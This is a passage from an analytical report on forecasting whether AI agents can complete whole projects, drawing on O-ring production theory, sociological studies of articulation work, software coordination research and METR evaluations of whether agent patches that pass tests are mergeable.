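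The flat slope is only limited evidence that AI can complete whole projects. Most of the O*NET tasks take between 20 minutes and 10 hours, so a success rate for 200-hour tasks is again an extrapolation. The scorers also judged each answer separately, and no later work depended on it. If a project needs five such answers, each with an independent 60% chance of being acceptable, and fails if any one is unacceptable, it succeeds 8% of the time. A flat slope also makes horizons a poor measure of progress, because raising the success rate by about 8 percentage points lengthens the horizon tenfold. Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 80 to 95% on most such tasks by 2029 if the trend continues, and near-perfect rates several years later.

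### Projects as strong as their weakest part

Multiplying the chances, as every calculation above does, assumes that one failed part ruins the project. The economist Michael Kremer studied an economy in which production works this way in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Kremer's production function is

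output = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

Here n is the number of tasks, and each q, between 0 and 1, is the quality of a worker's work on one task, measured as the share of the product's full value it preserves. k is capital, α sets how much capital adds to output, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital when everyone works perfectly. Because the qualities multiply rather than add, a brilliant designer can't make up for a careless welder.

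Improving one task therefore raises the overall chance of success more when the other tasks are already likely to succeed. In our project, raising one stage from 50% to 87.5% while the other four stay at 50% increases the overall chance from 3% to 5%. If the other four are already at 87.5%, the same improvement increases it from 29% to 51%. So steady progress on individual tasks can have little visible effect on whole projects for a long time and then a large one.

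Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb apply Kremer's function to automation in *O-Ring Automation* (2026). In their model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among tasks, and spending more time on a task improves its quality. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the rest and does them better. Automating one task therefore changes the gain from automating the next, and a firm may do best to automate several at once or none. Wages can rise while automation is partial, because the tasks people still do limit the value of everything else. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that forecasts which add up the automatable tasks in a job overstate how many workers AI will displace.

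Their argument is a good reason to distrust a forecast based on the share of tasks an agent can do. It is weaker for projects where a poor part only reduces the project's value or delays it. A clumsy chart doesn't make a report worthless, and a bug that a user finds in the second week may take an afternoon to fix. For work like that, the product of the success rates underestimates the chance that the project gets finished, and failures add repair time instead.

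### The limit on speed

Even if agents never fail at their part, the human part limits how much faster the project can go. Let h be the share of the original effort that people still have to do, and suppose the agents do everything else s times faster than people did. If the work happens one piece after another, then

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Gene Amdahl made the same argument about parallel computers in 1967. If people still do 30% of the 200 hours of work, the project takes at least 60 hours however fast the agents are, so it can finish at most 3.3 times faster. Agents that work ten times faster than people already make the project 2.7 times faster, so speeding them up further adds little. Cutting the human share to 10% would raise the limit to ten times.

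The human hours may also grow. If people have to spend 20 extra hours reading and repairing what the agents produced, the human part becomes 80 hours and the limit drops to 2.5 times.

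## What studies of articulation work found between the tasks

In the calculations for the 200-hour project, people still do some of the work, but the calculations don't show what that work is. Sociologists have observed people doing this kind of work since the 1980s. They call it articulation work, which means fitting tasks, people and resources together so that joint work can proceed. "Articulation" here has its older sense of joining parts, as in an articulated lorry.

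### Strauss in the hospital

The sociologist Anselm Strauss and three colleagues developed the idea of articulation work on hospital wards, and published the research as *Social Organization of Medical Work* in 1985. They treated the care of each patient as a project. In an essay from the same year, reprinted in *Creating Sociological Awareness*, Strauss calls all of a project's tasks its arc of work. He also distinguishes the division of actions (what needs doing) from the division of actors (who does it).

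*The Articulation of Project Work* (Strauss, 1988) shows why answering both questions isn't enough. After some operations, nurses have to prevent chest infections by getting the patient to breathe deeply and cough up phlegm regularly. On a task list this is one line, and the patient can do much of it alone. But coughing hurts after surgery, so the nurse has to pick a time when the pain is not at its worst, which depends on the medication a physician prescribed. The patient also has to know why the coughing matters. Staff try to explain this before the operation, because afterwards the patient is often too heavily medicated to understand, but in an emergency there may be no time. A patient who never heard the explanation may refuse to cough. The ward may then need a breathing machine and a respiratory therapist, whose visits have to fit with the work of a nurse who may be running late because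 of someone else. None of these steps is difficult, but they go wrong because each depends on the others.

Strauss uses "articulation work" only for the specifics of putting tasks and subprojects together. A wider "articulation process" includes securing resources, dividing the labour, matching tasks to what motivates people, and supervising the result. People keep all of this going by negotiating, persuading and teaching, and sometimes by manipulating or coercing each other. Everyone on a project does some of it, whatever their title. Strauss describes the secretaries on research projects as heroic coordinators who get little credit.

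How much articulation work a project needs depends on how routine it is as well as how complex. Replacing a smashed hip is complex, but surgeons have done it thousands of times, the steps are clear beforehand, and the hospital has a backup for a power failure. The coordination can seem automatic even to the people doing it, but Strauss points out that it rests on years of earlier negotiation, training and equipment development, which become visible only when something goes wrong. The first human-powered flight across the English Channel, by contrast, was a new undertaking with a fairly simple organisation. A project can also stop being routine partway through. A routine operation leads to a complication, the treatment for that has side effects, more specialists arrive, people lose their tempers, and the case turns into what Strauss and colleagues call a "cumulative mess".

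Two projects of 200 hours can therefore need very different amounts of articulation work. A software company that moves its tenth customer to a new database has scripts, a checklist and people who remember the first nine moves. An agent that takes over the first move has to solve coordination problems that people have already solved by the tenth.

### Why a longer task list doesn't help enough

Suchman (1983), an anthropologist's study of office procedures, treats adding missing items to a task list as an endless job. No procedure specifies exactly how to apply it to a particular case, so part of the work is working out what the procedure means each time.

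Elihu Gerson and Susan Leigh Star generalized the argument in *Analyzing Due Process in the Workplace* (1986). They define articulation as everything involved in assembling, scheduling, monitoring and coordinating the steps of a production task. This includes carrying on despite glitches, conflicting opinions and poor knowledge of local circumstances. Because real workplaces are open to outside events, nobody can anticipate every contingency, even in theory. So no formal description of the work can be complete, and someone has to deal with whatever it leaves out. Adding a contingency plan doesn't solve this, because people have to interpret the plan too.

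This is a convincing argument that descriptions of work are incomplete, but it doesn't show that the gaps are large. An incomplete description may still cover nearly everything that happens in a week, as the hip replacement suggests.

Schmidt and Bannon (1992), in *Taking CSCW Seriously*, brought the idea of articulation work into computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), the study of how people use computers to work together. They argued that the field should find out what support cooperative work requires, including support for dividing, allocating and scheduling tasks, so they saw articulation work as something software could help with.

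Designers have to see articulation work before they can help with it. In *Making Work Visible* (1995), Lucy Suchman observes that the better people do many kinds of service work, the less the beneficiaries notice it. Star and Strauss (1999), in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, add that no work is inherently visible or invisible. We infer that work is being done from indicators such as straining muscles or a finished object, and which indicators count depends on the setting. In their cases, as the podcast Talking About Organizations summarises them, people sometimes see only the product, sometimes only the worker, and sometimes neither.

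In a software company, the usual indicator of work is merged code. If an engineer spends half an hour finding out that another team is about to delete a table that a new feature relies on, and the two teams agree on a different date, the repository may contain no trace of it. Benchmark tasks built from merged code are therefore based on a record that omits much of the articulation work.

### A telephone company and a print shop

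Patricia Sachs's *Transforming Work* (1995) describes a telephone company that installed a trouble-ticket system. The system turned each reported fault into a ticket and routed it from worker to worker. Each worker did the step on the ticket, recorded it and sent the ticket on.

The designers had modelled a repair as a sequence of steps. They left out the conversations in which workers at different points on a line figured out the fault together, and treated such talk as time away from the job. Once the tickets replaced these conversations, workers saw only their own piece of a fault. They found it harder to diagnose problems jointly and lost a good way of learning from each other. In the redesign that Sachs reports, the company dropped the automatic routing and created a position to coordinate the workers.

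*Workflow From Within and Without* (Bowers, Button and Sharrock, 1995) describes a similar episode more fully. A British printing firm with over 2,000 employees had taken over the printing for a government organisation at three sites. The contract required the firm to record shop-floor work as it happened, so that the customer could check at monthly meetings what it was paying for. The firm installed a system that the study calls PRINTFLOW PF2. Operators had to use keypads around the shop floor to enter who was starting which process on which job, and later the materials and waste.

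Every print job came with a paper docket and a delivery date, but the operators seldom worked strictly in date order. A skilled operator looked through the in-tray for a long, simple job, such as several thousand copies on white paper, and set it running to free up time to scan the next few jobs and clean up their pages. For a regular monthly report, staff might print the covers before the contents arrived. They could hear from a change in a machine's pitch that its paper was running out, and whoever was nearest refilled it. At one site, a window separated the shop floor from the counter where a worker called Mary served customers. The office gave her extra jobs that were easy to put down when a customer came in. When the shop floor got busy, staff could pass her another with just a glance through the window and a nod.

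PF2 couldn't record most of this. It modelled a job as a series of processes, each with a single operator who did nothing else at the same time, and the office had to register the job before any process began. An operator who started a job before it was registered had no number to enter, so the firm risked charging for work that its own records didn't show. An operator with a long run in progress couldn't log scanning done during the run, although scanning took the most labour and the firm wanted to bill it separately. When three people shared a big job, they had to agree on one to record as having done it, which made the other two look idle. Anyone who covered for a colleague at lunch had to log in as that colleague. A complicated entry could take several minutes, and recording a job of two copies took about as long as recording one of twenty thousand.

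The London site tried to use the system as the designers intended, using its built-in workarounds. One let operators record a batch of small jobs together and then divided the paper equally among them, so a job printed entirely on white could be recorded as using 0.09 sheets of blue. The staff worked overtime every week. In six months, they emptied their in-trays within a working day only once, after PF2 had been down for three days. The two northern sites stopped using the keypads. Operators wrote on the dockets as they worked, and an administrator typed everything into PF2 at the end of the day or the next morning. This satisfied the contract but lost the live view of the shop floor, which had been one of the system's main attractions.

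The trouble with PF2 came from having to report the work as a list of separate tasks. The software did none of the printing and did not stop anyone from doing the jobs in whatever order they liked, so the case is strong evidence about task lists but weak evidence about automation. Bowers and colleagues decline to call the software's model simply wrong, since it gave the customer an account of the work that the operators' own methods did not. They allow that such a system might be reasonable if the firm planned for the extra labour and included it in the price.

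Software developers face a similar problem when they split up a product and have to put it together again. In *Recomposition*, Grinter studies this reassembly at three software development organisations and classes it as articulation work. Strauss cites research by Star on an artificial intelligence group whose members would take a problem out of the main project, work on it alone for a while and then "restore" it. Restoring it could be hard, partly because each returning piece changed what the main project was about.

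### The glue work that a benchmark task supplies

The table groups the findings of these studies into eight kinds of glue work, using the example of an online shop moving its payments to a new provider. The last column compares each kind with a task like those METR uses.

| Glue work | In the payments project | In a METR-style task |
|---|---|---|
| Settling the aim | Finance wants lower fees and customer support wants fewer failed payments, so someone has to decide which matters more. | Ready-made: the instructions state the goal. |
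| Gathering context | An engineer asks a former colleague why the old code waits two seconds before it retries a refund. | Ready-made: the instructions and files hold what the solver needs. |
| Ordering tasks | The team leaves refunds until last because the accountants are closing the books. | Partly ready-made: the agent orders its own steps, but nobody else's. |
| Negotiating resources | The security team has one reviewer, and two other projects want the same week. | Ready-made: the evaluator provides the machine, tools and budget. |
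| Noticing that parts do not fit | The checkout counts in cents and the reporting tool in euros, though each passes its own tests. | Partly tested: the agent has to make its own code fit the files it receives. |
| Recovering from surprises | The provider changes its interface two weeks before the launch. | Partly tested: the agent meets bugs and its own mistakes, but the surroundings seldom change. |
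| Keeping commitments | A manager has promised a large customer no interruptions in December and needs early warning of a delay. | Absent: the agent has no one to make promises to. |
| Deciding that the work is done | A few payments in a thousand still fail, and someone has to accept that or refuse. | Ready-made: the evaluator has already set the pass mark. |

In a benchmark task, four of the eight kinds of articulation work are done before the agent starts, and one isn't needed. The agent does part of the other three, and long tasks are most informative about these. An agent that spends the equivalent of a working week on a complicated program has to plan, find mismatches and recover from its own errors many times, so time horizons do provide some evidence about articulation work.

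There is a good reason benchmarks leave these items out. To explain why a hospital can't work like a factory, Strauss lists the conditions under which a factory can organise production: uniform products, clear goals, predictable tasks, few decisions and unambiguous evaluation. A benchmark needs much the same conditions, because an evaluator who wants to compare twenty models has to use the same goal and pass mark every time. If one agent had to negotiate with a helpful security reviewer and the next with a grumpy one, the difference in their scores would be a poor measure of the agents.

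Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how far METR's tasks are from ordinary work by scoring them for messiness, their term for features of real work that benchmark tasks mostly lack, such as unclear goals or changing conditions. Out of 16 such features, the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks had 3.2 on average, and no task had more than eight. Writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. The scores describe the 2025 suite, and counting features gives them equal weight, though they surely aren't equally important. A payments project with a perfectly clear goal and a hostile finance department may be harder than one with five mild sources of confusion.

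### The bundling argument

Writers on AI forecasting have reached much the same conclusion without drawing on sociology. Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI asked why people still wrote their own emails in 2025, when the best models had time horizons of about an hour and most emails take much less time than that to write. Besides the limits of time horizons outside software and at high reliability, Ho's explanation is that real tasks come in bundles that are hard to separate.

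Ho illustrates the bundling with messages from the previous year's inbox. Writing the text of a reply was easy, but each reply also depended on knowledge or preferences. One message was about a possible job. A model could have written a polite reply in seconds, but it didn't know whether Ho was interested or when Ho was free to talk. Another message followed up on a project conversation that the model had not been part of. Others came from people who wanted advice about getting into Epoch's line of work, and answering them requires knowing what working there is like.

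As Ho says, some of this is simple to fix. For example, the user can give the model access to a calendar. But giving it access to what people said over lunch would mean recording their conversations, which raises privacy and security problems, and colleagues would have to accept being recorded.

Ho also has a good argument against splitting everything into pieces small enough for a model to handle. Each split creates context that someone has to carry from one piece to the next, and makes it harder to tell which piece caused a bad result. Without these problems, a model that could do every one-second task could run the whole economy, which is absurd, since any job is a long series of one-second tasks. The handoff calculation for the 200-hour project showed the same effect on a small scale.

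Steve Newman, a software engineer who co-founded the start-up behind Google Docs, argued that benchmark developers mostly test what is easy to test, which favours tidy, isolated tasks with clear success criteria. Benchmark tasks seldom include bargaining with a vendor, working something out with a colleague, or searching a company's internal pages for a fact missing from the instructions.

Newman also estimated part of the gap, allowing a factor of ten for the context that METR's contractors lacked and a factor of five for raising the success rate from 50% to 80%. The combined factor of 50 equals 5.6 doublings. This delays the forecast by 40 months at the seven months per doubling that METR then reported, or by 20 months at the recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling. Newman expected messier tasks and work outside software to add further years.

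Ho's examples show what this calculation can miss. Using a factor of ten means assuming that missing context only makes the task longer, so that a better agent will eventually get through it. That is reasonable when the context is somewhere in the code, as it often is for a contractor in an unfamiliar repository. An agent with ten times the horizon may work out why the payments code waits two seconds. But it will not learn from the code that finance and customer support disagree about the project's purpose. It has to ask them, and someone with the authority to do so has to settle the disagreement. Further doublings of the time horizon help with this only if they also make agents better at realising that they need to ask.

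The bundles are also not permanent. Burton, Cohen and Lounsbury (2016) describe our understanding of how organisations divide and allocate tasks as "limited and contested". If nobody is sure why certain tasks belong to one job, a firm may well find that it can separate them. Ho expects this kind of reorganisation and notes that automation has often needed it. The bundling argument therefore explains why a model that can write an email doesn't automatically take over an inbox, but it is much less useful for predicting how long that will last once companies start to redesign the work around agents.

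### Objections to using this research

The evidence is mostly qualitative. Bowers and colleagues observed three sites of one company, and some of Strauss's examples come from popular histories of the Second World War. Researchers can use this kind of fieldwork to discover work that nobody had written down and to see what happens when a new system doesn't account for it. They can't use it to estimate whether people will keep 10% or 60% of a project's hours. That estimate requires the measurements of coordination overhead that other researchers have made in software projects.

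Selection may also have skewed these studies toward failures, because a workflow system that causes weekly overtime makes a better case study than one that everybody uses without trouble. Version control is a counterexample. It records every change to a program and warns developers when their edits conflict, which has replaced coordination that small teams once managed by talking across the room. Developers no longer have to discover each conflict by accident, though they still argue about how to resolve it.

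Another objection is that these studies describe organisations made of people. Some of their articulation work exists because workers go to lunch, guard their status or need a reason to care about the task. A team of agents could avoid a fair amount of this work, but someone would still have to deal with the customer who audits the bill or the patient who refuses to cough. Agents also create new work. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (Çögenli, 2026) discusses the "continuity labour" of keeping a long collaboration usable despite an assistant's limited memory, in connection with a mobile app project.

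The sociologists' work faces an objection I find hard to answer, more so than any other: naming a kind of work does not show that a machine can't do it. Gerson and Star's argument rules out a complete script. PF2 was close to being one, with a 20-character display and no way to ask why a job had no number. A language-model agent can read the docket, send Mary a message and change its plan when she says no. People also work from incomplete plans, so incompleteness alone can't separate them from machines.

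Somebody or something has to settle the aim and find the context. A test that supplies both in advance can't show whether an agent could do this itself, though the agent might be excellent at it. To find out, an evaluator could give the agent the payments code without the reason for the two-second wait, leave the former colleague's address in the staff directory, and see whether the agent writes to ask about the wait before deleting the line.

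## What coordination costs in software projects

Fieldwork in hospitals and print shops found work that task lists omit, but did not measure how many hours it takes. Software is a good place to look for figures because most of METR's tasks are software tasks and programmers' tools record who changed what and when. Researchers have measured the hours people spend coordinating and the days that pass while they wait for each other. A time horizon includes neither, since METR times one person on a task that needs nobody else.

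### Dependencies and ways to manage them

*The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (Malone and Crowston, 1994) defines coordination as managing dependencies between activities, so tasks that don't depend on each other need no coordination. One task depends on another when it needs the other's result or resources, or must be timed around it.

Malone and Crowston match each kind of dependency with ways to manage it. Suppose five people at the online shop release a small feature that lets customers take a refund as store credit. One developer writes the server code and another the web page, a tester checks both, someone from customer support writes the help page, and a manager runs the release.

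| Dependency | In the release | One way to manage it | Another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared resource | Both developers want the only test server on Thursday. | Whoever asks first gets it. | The manager decides whose work is more urgent. |
| Producer and consumer: order | The tester can't start until the code is ready. | The developer sends a message on finishing. | Everyone can see the status of every task on a shared board. |
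| Producer and consumer: transfer | The code has to reach the tester's machine. | A program delivers the latest version every night. | The developer sends a version when the tester asks. |
| Producer and consumer: usability | The web page has to understand what the server sends. | Both developers follow a standard format. | They design a format together. |
| Simultaneity | The new page and the new server code have to go live together. | The team agrees on a time. | A program switches both at once. |
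| Task and subtask | "Refunds as credit" has to become separate pieces of work. | The manager divides up the goal. | The developers notice that two things they are already building nearly add up to it. |

The effort a dependency takes varies a lot with how people manage it. The two developers could easily lose a day to discussing what the server sends, but with a standard format they may never need to discuss it. Malone and Crowston also describe models of how to assign tasks. Having one central decision maker assign them all takes little coordination, but the system is then vulnerable if that decision maker fails. A market in which workers bid for tasks is more robust but takes more coordination.

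Real processes have many more dependencies than this release. Crowston interviewed 12 people about how a manufacturer handled changes, apparently to its software, and needed a two-page flow chart to show the process, according to AcaWiki's page on *A coordination theory approach to organizational process design*.

### Why larger teams pay more

In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Fred Brooks (1975), who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, explained why a project's cost grows with the number of people on it but its progress doesn't keep up. He pointed out that n workers form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If every pair has to coordinate, three people have 3 links to maintain, five have 10, ten have 45 and fifty have 1,225. Newcomers also need training, but that work grows only in proportion to their number.

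Suppose each pair of people on a team of n has to talk for one hour a week. Everyone then spends n − 1 hours of a 40-hour week talking, which leaves the team n(41 − n) hours for other work. Ten people have 310 hours, twenty have 420 and thirty have 330, so adding ten people to a team of twenty reduces its total output.

Brooks gives the example of a 12-person-month job that three people should finish in four months. The first quarter of the job takes them two months instead of one. If the estimate was wrong only for that quarter, nine person-months remain, and the manager adds two people to finish on time. One of the original three spends the third month training them, so the team completes only two person-months of work. Seven remain, but five people can do only five in the last month. The team also loses some finished work when it redivides the job, and it has to test for longer. Brooks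 concludes that the product will be just as late as if nobody had joined, and states what became Brooks's law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

Brooks admits to "oversimplifying outrageously", and his example shows it. If redividing the work and the extra testing took no time, the five people would finish about 4.4 months into the project, while the original three would need five months. Adding the newcomers delays the project only if these two tasks take more than three person-months, and Brooks doesn't measure either.

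The count of pairs also assumes that everyone has to talk to everyone else. Conway (1968), in *How Do Committees Invent?*, had already used nearly the same figure, about half the square of the headcount, to explain why organisations must restrict communication if anyone is to get work done. These restrictions shape the product, because two parts of a system can exchange something only if the groups that designed them agreed on an interface. Groups that can't talk to each other therefore can't design parts that work together. Conway concludes that organisations produce systems whose structure copies the way they communicate.

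In one of Conway's examples, a research firm assigned five people to a COBOL compiler and three to an ALGOL compiler. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three. This is only an anecdote, and Conway says the Harvard Business Review rejected the paper for not proving its thesis. Conway also concedes in a footnote that the claim may be trivial, depending on what counts as negotiation between groups.

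In 2006, Marcelo Cataldo and colleagues showed how to calculate which pairs of developers need to coordinate:

coordination requirements = A × D × Aᵀ

Here A is a table of which developer works on which file, D is a table of which files depend on one another, and Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. A positive entry for two developers in the product ADAᵀ means that one's files depend on the other's. Congruence is the share of these pairs who communicated. Five developers form ten pairs. If four of those pairs have dependent files and three of the four communicated, congruence is 75%, and a manager should expect trouble with the fourth.

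In the large project that Cataldo and colleagues analysed, changes took less time when congruence was higher. The pairs of people who needed to coordinate changed often, and many pairs crossed team boundaries. This makes it hard to solve the coordination problem permanently by dividing a program into nearly independent modules. Cataldo and Herbsleb object in *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures* that research on modular design treats coordination as static. The congruence calculation, however, leaves out people who edit no files, such as the manager in the refund release.

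### Hours spent coordinating

The classic measurements come from *People, Organizations, and Process Improvement* (Perry, Staudenmayer and Votta, 1994), which studied developers of a telephone switching system with more than 10 million lines of code, in an organisation with about 3,000 software developers. Thirteen of them kept a diary for a year, recording what they did in one-hour blocks. Although the work was mainly in its coding phase, they spent roughly half of their time on tasks other than coding. That half includes work a developer can do alone, such as design, so not all of it is coordination.

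To check the diaries, a researcher watched seven developers for five days each. They averaged 75 minutes a day of unplanned contact with colleagues, about 13% of a nine- to ten-hour working day. This figure excludes scheduled meetings and contacts in the test laboratory, so the true share of coordination must be higher.

The developers typically dealt with seven different people a day. One dealt with 17 on the day they started a change a customer had requested, and developers also dealt with about twice the usual number on other days spent changing existing code. Most of the extra contacts were requests for permission to change code that another developer owned. Calls for passwords, release information or a free slot in the laboratory were almost as common. Often the developers already had a solution and needed other people's help to implement it. A benchmark task would normally start with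 the permissions and passwords in place.

These habits are more than thirty years old. The developers received a median of nine e-mails a day and sent none, partly because it was quicker to walk over and ask. Chat programs have surely changed how people make such requests, and perhaps how long they take.

The share of time spent on coordination also depends on the stage of the project. *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development* (Herbsleb and Mockus, 2003) cites an eight-month telecommunications project in which meetings and work discussions took up about 50% of people's time in the first month and about 10% in the last. Benchmark tasks are more like the last month than the first because their goals and specifications are already settled.

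If people had to keep doing all the coordination and agents did everything else instantly, the earlier formula gives a maximum speedup of 7.7 times for a project that is 13% coordination and 2 times for one that is 50% coordination.

More documentation may not greatly reduce the hours spent on coordination. *Coordination in Large Scale Software Development* (Kraut and Streeter, 1991) compared 65 projects at a company with about 3,000 people in software development, using a survey that drew 563 usable answers. When respondents had a problem they couldn't solve alone, they relied far more on colleagues on the same project than on any other source. Respondents also rated documents, milestones and error tracking as less valuable than their heavy use would suggest.

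Projects that relied more on such formal procedures were no better coordinated once Kraut and Streeter controlled for factors such as project size and how settled the work was. Projects whose members knew many people outside the project were better informed, especially when the work was uncertain. Respondents rated these outcomes themselves, and a one-time survey can't establish causation. Still, the results suggest that an agent with access to every document in a company might lack its colleagues' most useful source of information, the people they know.

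*Coordination in large-scale software teams* (Begel, Nagappan and colleagues, 2009) reports a survey of 775 Microsoft engineers, who most often had to coordinate schedules and features rather than code or interfaces. An agent that can merge its code perfectly with everyone else's has therefore solved only the less common coordination problem.

### Days spent waiting

Timesheets show the hours spent on coordination if people record them honestly, but they may not show waiting, because a developer who can't continue with one job usually starts another. In the diaries that Perry and colleagues collected, a development took about 2.5 times as long as the hours that went into it, because developers worked on it only 40% of the time and otherwise waited or did something else.

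At that ratio, the 200-hour project takes twelve and a half weeks rather than five. If agents did the 200 hours of work in 20 and nothing else changed, the project would still take eight weeks. That is probably too pessimistic, because the largest part of the gap came from managers moving developers to higher-priority projects, whereas a company can run another copy of an agent. But most of the developers had two projects at once, and Perry and colleagues suspect that this was how the organisation coped with blocked work. Some of the time developers spent on other projects may therefore have been time when they were blocked on this one.

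Delays are also spread unevenly over a project. In a pilot study, Perry and colleagues found that coding often had the least blocking of any phase, probably because it depends less on outside experts and resources. Rainer re-analysed one developer's 30-month diary and found that waiting was more common near the beginning. A suite of mostly coding tasks therefore covers the work in which people are least likely to have to wait.

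Herbsleb and Mockus measured delay directly at the telecommunications company Lucent. They compared changes made at a single site with changes that involved several, using every change to two departments' software between July 1997 and July 1999 (2,227 in one and 4,974 in the other). They timed each change from its first edit to its last, so any wait before someone began was left out.

| | One site | Several sites |
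|---|---|---|
| First department | 5 days | 12.7 days |
| Second department | 7 days | 18 days |

The difference seems to come from the number of people involved rather than from distance. After Herbsleb and Mockus controlled for the number of people, the size of the change, how many modules it touched and some other factors, changes across several sites took no longer than others. But changes across several sites involved more people, and changes with more people took longer. This relationship held even when they excluded changes made by one person. They finished analysing the first department before they looked at the second, which had different products, staff and locations, and found the same relationship there. In a retrospective, *Building a Socio-Technical Theory of Coordination*, Herbsleb (2016) again calls the number of people a powerful predictor of delay.

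The study doesn't prove that extra people cause delay. An unexpectedly difficult change may take longer and also involve more people, even if it is no larger than others. The study also counts only people who requested the change or edited code, leaving out those who only gave advice.

In a survey of 92 people in the first department, respondents reported about two delays a month while waiting for information, a discussion or a decision from their own site, and about two more from other sites. The local delays lasted 0.9 days on average and the others 2.4. The missing answer may have taken someone only five minutes to give, so saving an hour of labour is very different from avoiding a day of waiting.

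### How much coordination the result requires

All of these figures describe teams of people, mostly in large telecommunications companies, and they don't show how much coordination the finished software needed. The Lucent results suggest that it needed less coordination than took place. Changes of similar size involved more people when the work crossed sites, so part of the coordination came from how the company had divided the work. Conway's argument supports the same conclusion, since a company may need to connect two modules only because two departments each built one.

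Teams can also coordinate too little. Kraut and Streeter's respondents thought they consulted people outside their projects less than they should, and a congruence below 100% means that some people with dependent work never talked. So the measured hours may be more or less than the project needs, and a forecaster can't simply apply the 13% or the factor of 2.5 to a project that agents carry out.

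It is more useful to ask which of a project's dependencies would remain if a single worker did everything. In the refund release, nobody would have to tell the tester that the code was ready, and the two developers would no longer compete for the test server. The new page and server code would still have to go live together. Customer support would still need to know the release date, and someone would still have to decide whether store credit expires.

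## How to check whether a passed test means finished work

The refund release is finished when the people who asked for it accept it, but a benchmark counts a task as finished when its automated tests pass. An agent can pass those tests with work that nobody would accept, so a time horizon may overstate the work an employer could use. A forecaster needs to know how large that overstatement is and whether it is shrinking.

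### Messy tasks

METR first looked for such a gap in its 2025 time-horizon paper, using messiness scores that count how many of 16 messy features a task has. It compared the agents' success on each task with the success predicted from the task's length. Each additional feature lowered success by about 8 percentage points, and messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length did not.

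On this estimate, an agent that completes half of the tasks with the average score of 3.2 would complete only about 27% of equally long tasks with a score of 6. At a score of 9, the lowest METR would give to writing a good research paper, it would complete about 3%. The 3% figure is unreliable, because no task in the suite scored above 8 and a straight line gives success rates below zero at slightly higher scores. But the penalty is clearly large within the range METR tested.

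Agents nevertheless improved about as fast on messier tasks as on less messy ones. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks shorter than an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both groups. METR found no sign of a plateau in the messier group.

### Lower levels and slower trends

As with errors in a reported horizon, a shorter horizon on real work delays all forecasts by the same amount, while slower growth in the horizon delays distant forecasts most. Starting from OpenAI's o1, METR calculated that halving the model's horizon would delay the arrival of a one-month horizon by about seven months, while doubling the time the horizon takes to double would delay it by 4.8 years.

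Maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors on METR's five repository issues. Measured in maintainers' hours, an agent's time horizon would be shorter by the same factor, which is 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or a delay of 8 to 15 months at the recent pace. The delay stays the same for longer tasks only if the ratio does too, and five issues are too few to show whether it does. METR also mentions a bias in the other direction, because the people it timed were probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which makes its tasks look shorter than they would be for most employees.

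The similar trends on messy and tidy tasks support extrapolating the chart, but they are limited evidence. METR designed these experiments to detect large differences in trend, and it does not rule out meaningfully slower progress on the tasks that automating a software engineer's job would require. A program scored even the messiest tasks in the suite, so none of them tested whether a person would accept the work.

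### Patches that pass but aren't ready

Holistic scoring means judging whether someone could use a piece of work as it stands, rather than whether it passes automatic tests. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two large open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. One issue was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a string without splitting an emoji. The projects' maintainers had taken 20 minutes to four hours per issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. The researchers read every issue and concluded that none required private knowledge, so missing context probably doesn't explain the results.

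The agent passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time (give or take 19 percentage points), roughly as expected from its time horizon of about an hour. The researchers then reviewed 15 of its patches (sets of code changes), each for a different issue, and found that none was ready to merge into the project's main code.

Only four of the 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and three broke the project's formatting or typing rules. Two had other quality problems, such as verbose or hard-to-maintain code. One got the core function wrong despite passing every test. Most of these faults were about as common among the 11 patches that had failed, so passing the tests showed very little about the rest of the work.

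METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch ready to merge, or 42 minutes when failed patches are included. The 26 minutes are about a third of the time the maintainers originally took. METR calls these estimates very rough, and the original authors did not make them. If they are about right, the agent could save a developer time even if it finished no issues. Under this report's definition of project automation, though, each repair is an intervention.

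Only four patches passed, so the finding that reviewers would accept none of them could easily mislead. If reviewers accepted half of all passing patches, they would reject all four in a sample this size about 6% of the time. Both projects are also mature and have unusually strict standards, whereas a start-up's prototype might not need thorough documentation or much testing.

### What maintainers accept

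A larger study, METR (2026), followed in March and used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent sees the issue and the code as it was before the fix, but not the tests, and its patch counts as a success if it passes every test. METR recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the 12 projects, to review 296 patches that five models had written for 95 issues. The models were released between mid-2024 and September 2025. All but 31 patches had passed the tests.

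The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without knowing which patches came from people. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, although on average they rated them 90% of the way to mergeable. Reviewers evidently disagree about the last few improvements, so a rejection doesn't always mean that the work is bad.

To allow for noise in maintainers' decisions, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the maintainers' acceptance rates were 35 percentage points below the test scores before the adjustment and 24 points below after it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after this adjustment.

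Some rejections concerned style or the project's conventions. In others, the patch didn't solve the problem or broke other code, which is more serious because the tests are meant to catch those failures. The reasons for rejection varied by model. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, while GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

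Several of the study's conditions favoured the agents. Maintainers ignored missing tests, and METR removed leftover debugging files before the review. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally run. However, human developers can usually revise a patch after feedback, and the agents couldn't. METR therefore doesn't present the result as a comparison of humans and AI under equal conditions.

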